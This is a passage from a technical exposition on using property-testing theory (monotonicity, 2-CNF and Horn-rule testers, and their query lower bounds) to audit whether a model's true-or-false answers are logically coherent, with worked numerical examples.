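Even when a test is robust, a function at a greater distance can fail fewer checks. The linearity test described earlier is robust, but Goldreich (2016) reports in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that, for some kinds of inputs and outputs, some functions at a distance of 25% fail 37.5% of the checks, while others at a distance of about 31% fail only 35%. An auditor can therefore use the failure rate to bound the distance, but should not use it to rank two models by how incoherent they are.

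### Choosing which pairs to check

The ladder can be checked with far fewer than all 499,500 closure pairs. Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, describes a smaller set that adds a few well-chosen shortcuts. One way to build it is to pair the middle statement with every other statement, and repeat this within each half, each quarter and so on. For 1,000 statements, this gives 7,987 pairs. Any two statements are then either paired directly or both paired with a statement between them.

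This set of shortcut pairs is robust. We call a statement good if it appears in no violated shortcut pair. Two good statements can't conflict, because the one or two shortcut pairs that link them all pass. So every violated pair in the closure includes a statement that is not good, and by the covering rule there must be at least εN such statements. Each of them appears in a violated shortcut pair, and a pair contains only two statements, so at least εN/2 shortcut pairs are violated. The set has at most N log₂ N pairs, so the failure rate is at least ε/(2 log₂ N).

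For the city table, in which half the answers have to change, the three ways of choosing pairs compare as follows:

| Pairs to draw from | Number of pairs | Violated | Failure rate | Random checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring | 999 | 1 | 0.1% | 2,992 |
| Shortcuts | 7,987 | 500 | 6.3% | 47 |
| Closure | 499,500 | 250,000 | 50.1% | 5 |

A larger set of pairs is not always better. Shortcuts do worse than the closure in this table, but their floor falls in proportion to ε rather than ε², so they guarantee more when the distance is small. For a ladder of 1,000 statements at a distance of 1%, shortcuts guarantee a failure rate of at least about 0.05%, and the closure only 0.01%. Shortcuts also keep their guarantee when the answers are probabilities, whereas random closure pairs can then miss a great deal, even on a ladder.

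Goldreich notes that adding many copies of the same checks can destroy robustness. Suppose an auditor adds 500 million copies of the pair "more than 2 thousand" and "more than 1 thousand" to the closure of the city ladder. Every copy passes because the model rejects both statements. The failure rate drops from 50% to 0.05%, even though no answer has changed. Generating thousands of rewordings of one easy implication has the same effect.

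Checking neighbouring pairs can work better for other sets of statements. Suppose a permit applicant can hand in any combination of ten possible documents, and extra documents never hurt. There are 1,024 statements of the form "an applicant with these documents will get the permit". Each implies the statements with one document added, which makes 5,120 neighbouring pairs. This structure is called a hypercube, and it is the standard case in research on monotonicity. Raskhodnikova presents a proof that with n documents, a table that is ε-far from coherent fails at least a fraction ε/n of the checks on neighbouring pairs. At a distance of 10%, that is at least 1% of the checks. A ladder of about the same size can be just as far from coherent and fail only 0.1% of its neighbouring checks.

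The difference comes from how many chains of arrows connect the statements. If a model accepts one statement and rejects another that follows from it, its answer must switch from true to false somewhere along every chain between the two. The ladder has only one chain, and all 250,000 contradictions in the city table run through the same neighbouring pair. In the permit example, two selections that differ by five documents are connected by 120 chains, one for each order in which the documents can be added. If the model contradicts itself on those two selections, every chain contains at least one violated neighbouring pair, and no single pair lies on all 120 chains.

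## How many answers are needed when every rule links two statements

Ladders and hypercubes have regular shapes, so an auditor can work out in advance which pairs are worth checking. Most collections of statements are less regular. Fischer and colleagues found a tester that works for any implication graph, using a number of queries roughly proportional to √N. The tester also handles rules that do not look like implications.

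### Rules written with "or"

A two-literal formula, also called a 2-CNF formula, is a list of rules that must all hold, each joining two literals with "or". A literal is a statement or its negation. For example, the rule that a meeting can't be on both Monday and Tuesday becomes "it is not on Monday, or it is not on Tuesday". The rule that a blackbird is a bird becomes "this animal is not a blackbird, or it is a bird". A rule that at least one of two statements must be true already has this form.

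Fischer and colleagues prove that testing whether a table of answers satisfies a two-literal formula is essentially the same problem as testing monotonicity. Every arrow is already a two-literal rule, so monotonicity testing is a special case. To turn two-literal rules into arrows, we add the negation of every statement to the collection, which doubles its size to 2N. The rule about the meeting becomes two arrows, one from "Monday" to "not Tuesday" and one from "Tuesday" to "not Monday". The auditor needs no extra queries, because flipping the answer to a statement gives the answer to its negation.

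If the original table needs k changes to satisfy the formula, the doubled table needs at least k changes to become coherent. A table that was ε-far is therefore at least ε/2-far after doubling. The proof is hard because the smallest repair of the doubled table might accept both "Monday" and "not Monday", which matches no set of answers to the original statements. Fischer and colleagues show how to remove these clashes one group at a time without creating new contradictions or changing too many of the original answers.

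The same equivalence applies to some problems unrelated to beliefs. For example, given a record of who knows whom, a tester for implications can test whether everyone on a guest list knows everyone else, or whether you would have to remove many people to make that true.

### Comparing every answer with every other

The general tester arranges the graph in two layers. Every statement appears in one layer as a premise and in the other as a conclusion, with an arrow wherever the closure has one. The tester draws 2√(N/ε) statements at random from each layer and asks the model about each one once. It then checks every drawn premise against every drawn conclusion and rejects if any pair is violated.

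For a million statements and ε = 1%, that means 20,000 statements from each layer, or 40,000 queries in total. Suppose the table is 1%-far from coherent. By the matching result in the last section, it has at least 10,000 violated pairs that share no statement. The rest is counting:

1. A randomly drawn premise is the first statement of one of these pairs with probability at least 1%, so 20,000 draws should include about 200 of them.
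2. Each of the 200 has a partner among the million conclusions. A randomly drawn conclusion is one of those partners with probability 1 in 5,000, so 20,000 draws should include about four.
3. If we expect four contradictions, the probability of finding none is about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

In general, with q draws from each layer, the expected number of contradictions is at least about εq²/N. Setting q to 2√(N/ε) makes this lower bound four for any N. Even allowing for an unlucky first step, Fischer and colleagues show that the probability of missing every contradiction is at most about 14%, below the permitted one third.

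The same effect makes it more likely than not that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Here, 40,000 answers form 400 million pairs of a premise and a conclusion. An auditor who uses the same 40,000 queries on separately drawn pairs can compare only 20,000 pairs.

The difference is largest for collections that combine a long ladder with many unconnected pairs, like the one in the last section. Suppose 980,000 of the million statements form a ladder that the model answers coherently, and the other 20,000 form 10,000 separate implication pairs, all of which the model violates. A random closure pair then has a 1 in 48 million chance of being violated. An auditor who draws pairs independently needs about 53 million of them to find a contradiction with probability 2/3, and about 144 million to find one with probability 95%.

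The auditor can also use the same sample for both layers. By asking about each of roughly 17,300 statements once and comparing the answers in both directions, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting a table that is 1%-far from coherent.

The number of queries grows with the square root of N, so the tester saves more time on larger collections. At ε = 1%, it needs 400,000 queries for section one's 100 million statements, which cuts the time from 28 hours to about seven minutes. For the trillion statements, it needs 40 million queries, which cuts the time from 32 years to 11 hours.

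### The cost of knowing the arrows

These figures count only the questions put to the model. Yoshida (2026), in *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs*, states the usual convention explicitly: the tester has the whole graph from the start, and any computation on it is free. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one whose arrows never lead back to where they began.)

In a real audit, someone has to decide which of the 400 million sampled pairs are implications. A computer can do this almost instantly if the statements come from a taxonomy or a numerical scale. If they are ordinary sentences, a person judging one pair a second without a break would need almost 13 years.

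A program can judge the pairs faster, but its mistakes can look like contradictions. If it wrongly marks one pair in a million as an implication, it adds 400 false arrows. If the model accepts half of all statements, about 100 of these arrows will look violated even if the model is perfectly coherent, whereas a table that is exactly 1%-far may produce only four real contradictions. A tester that automatically rejects a model for any apparent violation would reject almost every model. It is sensible to have a person read the hundred or so flagged pairs before anyone announces a contradiction.

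If the program overlooks some implications, it can miss contradictions. If it overlooks half of them, independently of the model's mistakes, the expected number of contradictions found falls from four to two, and the probability of finding none rises from 1.8% to 13.5%.

### Graphs that hide their contradictions

Fischer and colleagues show that there is a limit to how far below √N queries a tester can go if it must work on every graph. They use the graphs mentioned in the last section, whose arrows divide into many sets of disjoint pairs. Graph theorists call such a set an induced matching if the graph has no other arrows between the statements in it.

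Imagine that an adversary picks one of these matchings in secret. Outside it, the adversary rejects every premise and accepts every conclusion, as in the last section. Inside it, the adversary tosses a coin for each arrow and fills in the answers in one of two ways:

- In a coherent table, the premise and the conclusion get the same answer, either both true or both false.
- In an incoherent table, they get opposite answers, so about half the arrows lead from an accepted premise to a rejected conclusion.

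Either way, each answer inside the matching looks like a fair coin toss when seen alone. A tester can tell the two kinds of table apart only if it asks about both ends of an arrow in the secret matching. Suppose there are 10,000 matchings and the tester fixes a list of 50 questions. At most 25 × 25 = 625 arrows have both ends on the list. Even if each of these arrows comes from a different matching, the list includes both ends of an arrow from the secret matching at most 6.25% of the time. In general, with M matchings, a non-adaptive tester needs on the order of √M questions.

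The difficulty is fitting many large induced matchings into one graph. Fischer and colleagues use points with n whole-number coordinates. They choose many sets of n/3 coordinates, any two of which overlap in at most n/7. For each set, they draw arrows that lower every coordinate in the set by 2, which lowers the sum of those coordinates by 2n/3. They divide the possible sums into strips of width n/3, coloured blue, red and white in rotation, and keep only the arrows that start in a blue strip and end in a red one. Going down from blue to red means crossing a white strip. An arrow from another set lowers the first set's sum by at most 2n/7, which is less than the width of a strip, so no other arrow runs between the points of the matching.

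This gives N^(c/log log N) matchings, for some constant c, each containing a fixed share of the statements. A non-adaptive tester needs a number of queries of the same form, with a smaller constant. That number eventually exceeds any fixed power of log N but grows more slowly than even N^0.01. For adaptive testers, the argument gives a lower bound of only about log N / log log N queries, because replacing an adaptive test with a fixed list of queries can make it exponentially longer.

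The bound shows that no tester can handle every graph with a fixed number of queries, but it gives little information about collections of realistic size. With a thousand coordinates, the construction guarantees very roughly 16,000 matchings. A tester would then need something like a hundred queries, but the number of statements in the graph would have about 6,000 digits.

### Progress since 2002

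For true-or-false answers on general graphs, a wide gap remains between the √N tester and this lower bound. One obstacle is that induced matchings can't be both very large and very numerous. *Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Triangle-Listing and Spanners* (2026) cites a theorem by Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi that rules out graphs in which the number of induced matchings and the size of each both grow in proportion to the number of points. Yoshida lists stricter limits by Fox, Huang and Sudakov. For example, if each matching covers more than half the points, the number of matchings can't grow with the graph. But for smaller matchings, the known limits allow far more than anyone has constructed, so they don't determine how many queries a tester needs.

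Yoshida nearly settles the question for numerical answers. When answers can only be true or false, any extra arrow from an accepted premise to a rejected conclusion adds another contradiction. With numbers, an adversary can put the planted pairs slightly out of order while every other arrow holds by some margin, so the matchings no longer have to be induced. Yoshida fits in enough of these matchings to prove that non-adaptive testers need nearly √(N/ε) queries in the worst case. The method does not work for true-or-false answers, where the old gap remains.

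The same paper gives a faster tester for graphs with few direct arrows, meaning arrows that no chain of others can replace. It works for both kinds of answer. Suppose a million statements have two million direct arrows between them, and the table is 1%-far from coherent. For each of the 10,000 disjoint violated pairs, we can follow a chain of direct arrows from the accepted statement to the rejected one. At least one arrow on that chain is violated. There are then two possibilities:

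- If at least 740 or so direct arrows are violated, a few thousand random direct arrows will probably include one.
- If fewer are violated, the 10,000 chains have to share them, with more than 13 chains to an arrow on average. When 13 chains share a violated arrow, all 13 accepted statements imply all 13 rejected ones, which makes 169 contradictions. A random sample of statements is much more likely to include one of these.

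The second case resembles the city ladder, where every contradiction ran through the same neighbouring pair. Yoshida's tester works in both cases because it samples both direct arrows and individual statements. The number of answers it needs is proportional to m^(1/3)/ε^(2/3), where m is the number of direct arrows. In this example, that expression is about 2,700 and √(N/ε) is 10,000, although the two are multiplied by different constants.

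### Taxonomies and other simple shapes

For some graphs, the number of queries doesn't depend on N. One example is a taxonomy with a statement for each category, from "this animal is a blackbird" through "this animal is a bird" up to "this animal is a vertebrate". Each category has only one category directly above it, so the arrows form a tree. Fischer and colleagues' tester first picks 4/ε random statements and asks the model about each. For every statement the model rejects, the tester does the same with 4/ε random statements from the branch below, all of which imply the rejected one. At ε = 10%, this takes at most 1,640 queries, however large the taxonomy is.

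We call a rejected statement bad if the model accepts more than a fraction ε/2 of the statements in its branch. If at least a fraction ε/2 of all statements are bad, the first stage should draw about two of them, and the second stage should find about two contradictions below each one drawn.

If less than a share ε/2 of the statements are bad, the table is close to coherent. To repair it, we leave each rejected statement that isn't bad as it is, reject everything below it, and accept everything else. The new rejections change at most a share ε/2 of the answers, because few statements in those branches were accepted and separate branches of a tree don't overlap. The new acceptances change only answers to bad statements, which are less than a share ε/2 of the total.

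Fischer and colleagues also prove a constant bound for trees whose arrows point in arbitrary directions. Population ladders for a few cities also have a constant bound, because the last section's lower bound on their failure rate doesn't depend on N. For w ladders, 2w/ε² random closure pairs are enough, so 1,000 pairs would be enough to audit five cities at ε = 10%, whether each ladder had a hundred rungs or a million.

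It also helps if removing a few statements splits the graph into separate parts. If every chain of implications between two parts passes through one of k statements, any contradiction between the parts also produces a contradiction with one of the k. For example, a model that accepts "blackbird" and rejects "wings" will contradict one of those answers whether it accepts or rejects "bird". The tester asks about random statements together with the k that separate them from the rest, then repeats this within each part. This takes on the order of k·log N/ε queries and also works for probabilities.

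### Thirty risk factors

Suppose a clinic lists 30 risk factors for heart disease and has a statement, "a patient with exactly these factors is at high risk", for each of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) combinations. If each factor can only raise the risk, then each statement implies every statement that adds more factors. Bail decisions can have a similar structure, since a longer criminal record should never count in a defendant's favour. The clinic's statements form a hypercube, as in the permit example, here with n = 30, and the general tester would need more than 400,000 queries at ε = 10%.

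In *Testing monotonicity*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a test that needs far fewer queries, usually called the edge tester. It picks a random combination and a random factor, and compares the model's answers with and without that factor. The number of queries needed is proportional to n/ε. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2024) give a version of the underlying result with an explicit constant in *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing*. If the table is ε-far from coherent, at least ε·2ⁿ of the n·2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs violate the rule. Each check then finds a contradiction with probability at least 2ε/n, which is twice the minimum given in the last section. For 30 factors and ε = 10%, that is 1 in 150, so 448 checks, or 896 queries, find a contradiction with probability 95%.

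According to *A o(n) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions over the Hypercube*, this analysis is tight, so the edge tester can't do better in general. It does poorly when a model treats one factor backwards. Suppose the model calls every patient with fewer than 10 factors low-risk and every patient with more than 20 high-risk. In between, it looks only at smoking, and calls non-smokers high-risk and smokers low-risk. At least 46.9% of its answers would have to change to make the table coherent. But the edge tester changes only one of the 30 factors in each comparison, and a comparison can reveal the problem only if that factor is smoking.

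An auditor who adds several factors at once is more likely to include smoking. Adding one random factor to a random combination makes the check fail 3.1% of the time, and adding five raises this to 9.2%. But adding ten lowers it to 0.9%, because the contradiction appears only when both combinations have between 10 and 20 factors, so the first must have exactly 10.

The best jump here is close to √30, or about 5.5, because most combinations of n factors contain about half of them, give or take roughly √n. An auditor usually won't know the best jump for a given model, so Khot, Minzer and Safra (2015), in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems*, pick the jump's length at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √n. They prove that this path tester needs about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

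That improves on n/ε only if ε is larger than 1/√n, which is about 18% for 30 factors. With 30 factors and ε = 10%, √n/ε² is 548 and n/ε is 300, so the edge tester has the better guarantee, even though longer jumps work better on the model that gets smoking backwards. At that ε, the path tester has the better guarantee only above 100 factors. Khot and colleagues also show that, for testers that check independently drawn pairs, no guarantee of the form n^α/ε^β can beat the better of these two.

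### Whether follow-up questions help

Fischer and colleagues proved an early limit for one-sided testers with a fixed list of questions. They used n tables like the smoking example, one for each of n factors, with that factor running backwards. Two comparable combinations in the middle range differ in at most 2√n factors, so a list of q combinations can expose the backwards factor in at most (q − 1)·2√n of the n tables. With 10,000 factors, 26 questions can expose it in at most 5,000 tables, so they miss it at least half the time if the backwards factor is chosen at random. A tester that chooses its questions as it goes might still do better.

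Adaptive testers are harder to rule out. Aleksandrs Belovs and Eric Blais studied tables that divide the middle combinations into a huge number of cells. Each cell has a random list of √n factors, and a combination belongs to the cell if it includes every factor on that list but completes no other cell's list. Within a cell, the answer depends on one secret factor, which works in the right direction in coherent tables and backwards in incoherent ones. To tell the two kinds of table apart, a tester has to change the secret factor without leaving the cell. Removing many more than √n factors at once will almost certainly remove one on the list, which takes the combination out of the cell.

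An adaptive tester can learn which factors are safe to remove. It removes √n factors at a time, and if the combination stays in its cell, none of those factors was on the list. The tester can then add many new factors and remove equally many safe ones, which keeps the combination in the middle range. The number of factors it has tried grows with the square of the number of queries, so about n^(1/4) queries are enough to defeat these tables. Chen, Waingarten and Xie added a second layer of lists that also makes it risky to add factors, which raised the bound to about n^(1/3). Further layers didn't help, because each cell had its own secret factor, and a tester that tried a moderate number of factors in many cells would probably find the secret factor in one of them.

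Chen and colleagues solved this in November 2025 by using the same secret factor in every cell. In their coherent tables, each cell has a constant answer. In the incoherent ones, each cell follows the secret factor, either forwards or backwards at random. Trying the same factors in many cells no longer helps, so the tester has to work through nearly all n factors. The bound is about n^0.33 with 2 layers, n^0.4 with 4 and n^0.48 with 24. Adding layers brings the exponent as close to 1/2 as desired, so the bound nearly matches the path tester, which uses a fixed list of questions. In the worst case, an auditor therefore gains little by choosing questions based on earlier answers instead of fixing the list in advance.

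Each layer of the construction leaves fewer combinations in any cell, so the incoherent tables get closer to coherent as the bound improves. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) removes this problem by combining many copies of a table into a larger one. The larger table is coherent if the original is, but far from coherent by a fixed amount if the original is even slightly incoherent. This extends the bound to a fixed distance, which can be almost 35%. It is still an open question whether an adaptive tester can save a smaller factor than a power of n.

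For 30 factors, these exponents hardly matter. √30 is 5.5 and the cube root of 30 is 3.1, so the constants the theorems leave out matter more. The useful figure is the edge tester's 448 checks. If they all pass, the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence that 10% or more of the answers would have to change, though a table just under that limit could still need 107 million changes.

The result also gives equal weight to every combination, and most combinations are unlike ordinary patients. About 96% of them include between 10 and 20 of the 30 risk factors. Only 4,526, or 0.0004% of the total, include three or fewer. A model's answers could be contradictory throughout that group and still be almost perfectly coherent by this measure. If most of the clinic's patients belong to the group, the auditor should read all 4,526 answers and compare the 13,080 neighbouring pairs among them. If every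 pair passes, the model's answers about those patients are exactly coherent, with no sampling error.

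## When a rule has several premises, or the model supplies the rules

All the rules so far link two statements, but many ordinary inferences need more. "Ann is taller than Ben" implies nothing about Ann and Carl until we add "Ben is taller than Carl". The rule that A and B together imply C can be written as "not A, or not B, or C", which has three literals. Three answers are still enough to show a violation of such a rule. But the √N tester from the last section no longer works, and for some sets of rules no tester does much better than reading the whole table.

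Rules with several premises cause trouble because chaining them can produce longer rules. When each rule has one premise, "A implies B" and "B implies C" give "A implies C", which still links two statements, so the closure contains only pairs. But "A and B imply C" and "C and D imply E" give "A, B and D imply E", which links four statements, and each further step can add another premise. Answers may contradict each other only through a derived rule with thousands of premises, and an auditor whose scattered sample misses one of those premises will not find the contradiction.

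### A violation that is easy to show and hard to find

Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, prove that for some sets of three-literal rules, every tester needs a number of queries proportional to N. This holds even for adaptive testers and for testers that may sometimes reject a coherent table.

They use parity rules, which require an even number of the statements in a group to be true. For example, when a staircase light has a switch at each end, either none or exactly two of these statements are true: "the upstairs switch is up", "the downstairs switch is up" and "the light is on". A parity rule over three statements is equivalent to four three-literal rules, each forbidding one of the four patterns with an odd number of true statements.

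The proof starts with longer parity rules, whose statements are a random selection, with every statement in the same small number of rules. The tables that obey all of these rules form a random low-density parity-check code, a kind of error-correcting code that Robert Gallager introduced in 1963. An adversary picks one rule at random, and then a random table that breaks this rule and obeys all the others. Such a table has two properties:

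- It is far from coherent. A repair has to flip the broken rule without flipping any other. But in a random system, any small set of statements meets many rules in just one statement, and changing the answers in the set flips all of those rules. Only a set containing a fixed share of all the statements can avoid this.
- The broken rule is hard to find. A tester can try to cover many rules at once by adding them together, since two parity rules that share a statement combine into a new one in which the shared statement cancels out. If the broken rule is part of the sum, the sum fails too. But in a random system too few statements cancel, so a sum of many rules involves a large share of the collection. A tester that reads fewer answers can only check sums of a few rules, which leaves most of the rules unchecked.

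Adaptive queries don't help, because the answers to all but one of the statements in a parity rule reveal nothing about whether the rule holds. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use this to replace any adaptive tester with a fixed list of queries. They first change the tester so that it rejects only when the answers contain a contradiction. They then run it on a random coherent table they generate, record its queries, and make the same queries to the real table. The number of queries and the sum of the two error probabilities stay the same.

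The last step splits the long rules into rules about three statements each by adding new statements. For example, "an even number of A, B, C and D are true" becomes "an even number of A, B and Z are true" and "an even number of Z, C and D are true", where Z means that exactly one of A and B is true.

The theorem rules out a general tester like the one for two-literal rules, but it gives no information about collections of realistic size. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and each long rule in their proof links about 7 × 10⁵⁰ statements, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

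### Rules of the form "A and B imply C"

Few beliefs obey parity rules. Most rules with several premises are Horn rules, which state that the premises together imply a conclusion. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida prove in *Testing Assignments of Boolean CSPs* that Horn rules are as hard to test as parity rules in the worst case, even though a model that accepts every statement satisfies all of them. Testing some collections of two-premise Horn rules takes a number of queries proportional to N, even if the tester is adaptive.

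The proof turns parity rules into Horn rules by giving each statement a partner meant to be its opposite, such as "the upstairs switch is down" for "the upstairs switch is up". The rule about the staircase light then becomes 12 Horn rules, including "if the upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is down, the light is on". The proof extends a table for the original statements to the doubled collection by giving partners opposite answers.

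Horn rules cannot force partners to have opposite answers, so a repair might accept both "up" and "down" for the same switch. If a table accepts both for the upstairs switch, then whichever position it gives the downstairs switch, the rules require it to accept both "the light is on" and "the light is off". Rejecting both partners has a similar effect on other statements. A parity rule that contains one statement with the same answer as its partner therefore contains at least two. In the random system, however, for every small group of statements, some rule contains exactly one of them. Any repair that gives partners the same answer must do so on a fixed share of the collection, so it is large.

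Rules are easier to test when they form a tree, with each statement the conclusion of at most one rule and a premise of at most one. For example, "all the parts of this pump work" implies "this pump works", and working pumps imply a working cooling system. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida's tester queries about √(N/ε) random statements. For each accepted statement, it finds the nearest rejected sampled statement further up the tree. It then repeatedly queries the statement midway along the path between them until it reaches a rule with an accepted premise and a rejected conclusion, and queries that rule's other premises. With a million statements and ε = 1%, the tester needs about 10,000 random statements, up to a constant factor, and at most 20 or so further queries for each, plus one for each other premise of the rule it reaches.

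### Which kinds of rule are easy to test

Chen, Valeriote and Yoshida (2016), in *Testing Assignments to Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, classify rules by which ways of combining coherent tables always produce another coherent table. One way is to take three coherent tables and give each statement the majority answer. The result still satisfies a rule of the form "A implies B", because if the majority accepts A, at least two tables accept A, and those two also accept B.

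A Maltsev operation is another way to combine three tables. Wherever the first two tables agree, it returns the third table's answer, and wherever the last two agree, it returns the first table's. The combined table can violate an implication that all three tables satisfy. Suppose A implies B, and the first table accepts both statements, the second accepts only B, and the third accepts neither. The last two tables agree about A, so the combined table accepts A, as the first does. The first two agree about B, so the combined table rejects B, as the third does.

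The classification also uses near-unanimity votes, which combine a fixed number of tables and always ignore a single dissenter. Majority voting among three tables is the smallest example. The number of queries depends on which operations the rules survive:

- If they survive both majority voting and a Maltsev operation, a constant number of queries is enough.
- If they survive a near-unanimity vote but no Maltsev operation, a constant number is not enough, but a tester can manage with a vanishing share of N.
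- If they survive no near-unanimity vote, a tester with one-sided error needs a number of queries proportional to N.

Chen and colleagues prove the last of these results for collections that may include hidden statements, which take part in the rules but which the tester cannot ask about. Whether it holds in general without hidden statements is an open problem, but for true-or-false answers Bhattacharyya and Yoshida had already settled it. (Their lower bounds mostly allow some statements to count for more than others. The bound for Horn rules holds even when all statements count equally.)

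The rule "A and B imply C" fails the majority test. Suppose one table accepts only A, another accepts only B, and a third accepts all three statements. Each table satisfies the rule, but the majority accepts A and B and rejects C.

Votes among more tables fail too. A group of tables is decisive if the vote accepts any statement that exactly those tables accept. If two groups are decisive, so is their overlap. If one group accepts A, the other accepts B, and exactly the tables in both groups accept C, then every table obeys the rule. The vote accepts A and B, so it has to accept C to obey the rule as well. In a near-unanimity vote, every group that leaves out just one table is decisive. But the overlap of all these groups is empty, so the vote would have to accept a statement that every table rejects.

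For true-or-false answers, the worst cases compare as follows:

| Rule | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A and B have the same answer | constant |
| A implies B | more than constant, at most about √N |
| A, B and C are not all true | more than constant, at most about N^(2/3) |
| A and B imply C | proportional to N |
| An even number of A, B and C are true | proportional to N |

A rule over three statements is therefore not always hard. If three meetings have to share two rooms, they can't all take place at ten o'clock. If four tables obey a rule like this, so does the table that accepts only the statements accepted by at least three of them. Suppose all the rules on a million statements are of this kind, and a table is 1%-far from coherent. Rejecting every statement in a violated triple repairs it, so, by the same covering argument as for pairs, there are at least 3,333 violated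 triples that share no statement. An auditor who asks about 97,000 random statements can expect to read about three of these triples in full, and has a 95% chance of reading at least one.

### Whether a model should obey rules with several premises

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational believer has to obey these rules. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, an author has checked every claim in a new book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

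One response is that believing a statement just means giving it a probability above some threshold, say 0.95. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so anyone who believes A also believes B. But believing several statements doesn't guarantee believing their conjunction. If a book makes twenty independent claims and its author gives each a probability of 0.96, the author believes every claim, but the probability that they are all true is only 0.44.

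Using a threshold of one half to turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers, as the first section did, has the same problem. Coherent probabilities are a weighted average of coherent tables, one for each way the world might be. So accepting every statement with a probability above one half is a weighted majority vote among those tables, and the voting test applies. The vote preserves two-literal rules, apart from ties, but it can violate "A and B imply C". If the three tables in the earlier example are equally likely, A and B each have probability 2/3 and C has probability 1/3. A model with these coherent probabilities would accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

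Making such a model obey the rule can also make it less accurate. In the book example, accepting the twenty claims and rejecting their conjunction gives 1.24 expected errors over the 21 answers. The best coherent table also accepts the conjunction and has 1.36 expected errors.

Some philosophers defend closure, the principle that people should believe whatever follows from their beliefs taken together. (This is different from the closure of an implication graph.) Mark Kaplan argues that we need closure to make sense of ordinary criticism. We often refute people by showing that their claims together imply something absurd. Without closure, a historian could accept every step of the refutation and still keep every claim. Opponents of closure can reply that short refutations work without it, because a few very probable claims can't have a very improbable consequence. If three claims each have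 probability 0.99, anything that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.97.

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both closure and the link with probability. On his theory, the strongest thing a person believes must stay more probable than not after they learn anything compatible with it. This makes beliefs closed under conjunction, but it can leave a person with very few beliefs. If the book's author distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, the strongest belief that qualifies is that at least two of the twenty claims are true. Leitgeb accepts that what someone believes depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities.

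An auditor has to report violated implication pairs separately from violated rules with several premises, but doesn't have to settle this dispute. Either kind of violation proves that at least one answer is false. If the answers come from comparing probabilities with a threshold, a violated implication pair also proves that the probabilities are incoherent. A violated rule with several premises proves this only if the premises are so probable that the conclusion's probability must reach the threshold too.

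### When the model supplies the rules

So far the auditor has known the rules and tested the model's answers against them. But a model can also supply rules relating statements, such as "if Ann comes to the party, Ben will come". The auditor can collect these rules and check whether any assignment, meaning a way of marking each statement true or false, satisfies them all. This doesn't require asking the model who is coming. The distance is now the smallest number of rules the auditor must remove for some assignment to satisfy the rest.

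This distance can be measured against either of two totals. The dense model uses the number of rules that could exist. In *Testing Satisfiability*, Alon and Shapira consider rules that each link k statements, and call a set of rules far from satisfiable if at least εNᵏ of them must be removed to make the rest satisfiable. Their tester picks a random set of statements, collects every rule that involves only those statements, and checks whether any assignment satisfies all of these rules. The size of the random set is proportional to 1/ε² and does not depend on N.

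To see why this works, suppose we mark the sampled statements true or false one at a time. If the rules are far from satisfiable, then whatever the marks so far, at least a fraction ε/5 of all the statements are ones where either both marks would break a rule or each mark would rule out many options for other statements. A random statement therefore has a good chance of ending the attempt or substantially reducing the remaining options, and this can't happen many times before the options run out.

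A constant can still be very large. For three-literal rules and ε = 1%, Alon and Shapira's bound is 4 million statements. *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas with Applications in Property Testing* (Blais and Seth, 2024) gives a much smaller bound of about 5,400 statements at the same ε, with distance measured as a share of all possible triples and constant and logarithmic factors left out. But the auditor also has to find out which rules the model asserts among those statements, and they form 26 billion triples.

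The dense model is also a poor fit for beliefs, because most pairs of statements are unrelated. If each of a million statements appears in ten two-literal rules, there are 5 million rules but 500 billion pairs of statements. Deleting every rule would change only 0.001% of the pairs, so any such set of rules is nearly satisfiable under the dense model.

The bounded-degree model measures distance relative to the number of rules there can be. Each statement appears in at most Δ rules, and a set of rules is far from satisfiable if making it satisfiable requires removing at least εΔN of them. A query names a statement and returns one of the rules that involve it. With a language model, the auditor asks what follows from a statement or conflicts with it. The theorems assume that the language model's lists of rules agree, so a rule that involves both Ann and Ben appears whichever of them the auditor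 asks about.

### Horn rules become easy

In the bounded-degree model, testing Horn rules takes only a constant number of queries. Fei (2025), in *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries*, credits this result to 2011 work by Yuichi Yoshida. The rules include assertions ("A is true") and denials ("A and B are not both true") as well as implications. If they were all implications, marking everything true would satisfy them.

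A short argument shows why a constant is enough. Suppose every assignment breaks at least 10% of the rules. We start with the outright assertions and apply the implications in rounds, adding new conclusions each time. After any round, we can stop and mark everything derived so far as true and the rest as false. This assignment breaks an implication only if its last premise arrived in that round, because otherwise its conclusion would have arrived too. Each implication therefore breaks for at most one stopping point, so for at least one of the first 20 stopping points, the broken implications make up no more than 5% of the rules. The other broken rules, at least 5% of the total, must be denials that conflict with something derivable within 20 rounds. A tester that picks rules at random will soon find one of these denials and can then trace the derivation back.

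Rules of the form "A and B imply C" are thus as hard as possible to audit when the auditor tests answers against them, but easy when the auditor tests whether the rules can all hold together. The constant may be large in this case too. If each statement appears in three rules that link three statements each, tracing back 20 rounds could involve a trillion statements. In practice, the auditor would have to hope that derivations are short.

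### Two-literal rules and colliding walks

Testing two-literal rules takes at least about √N queries in the bounded-degree model. Until November 2026, no known tester used fewer than a fixed fraction of N queries. *A One-Sided Sublinear-Query Tester for Bounded-Degree 2SAT* (Yoshida, 2026) then gave one that nearly matches the lower bound.

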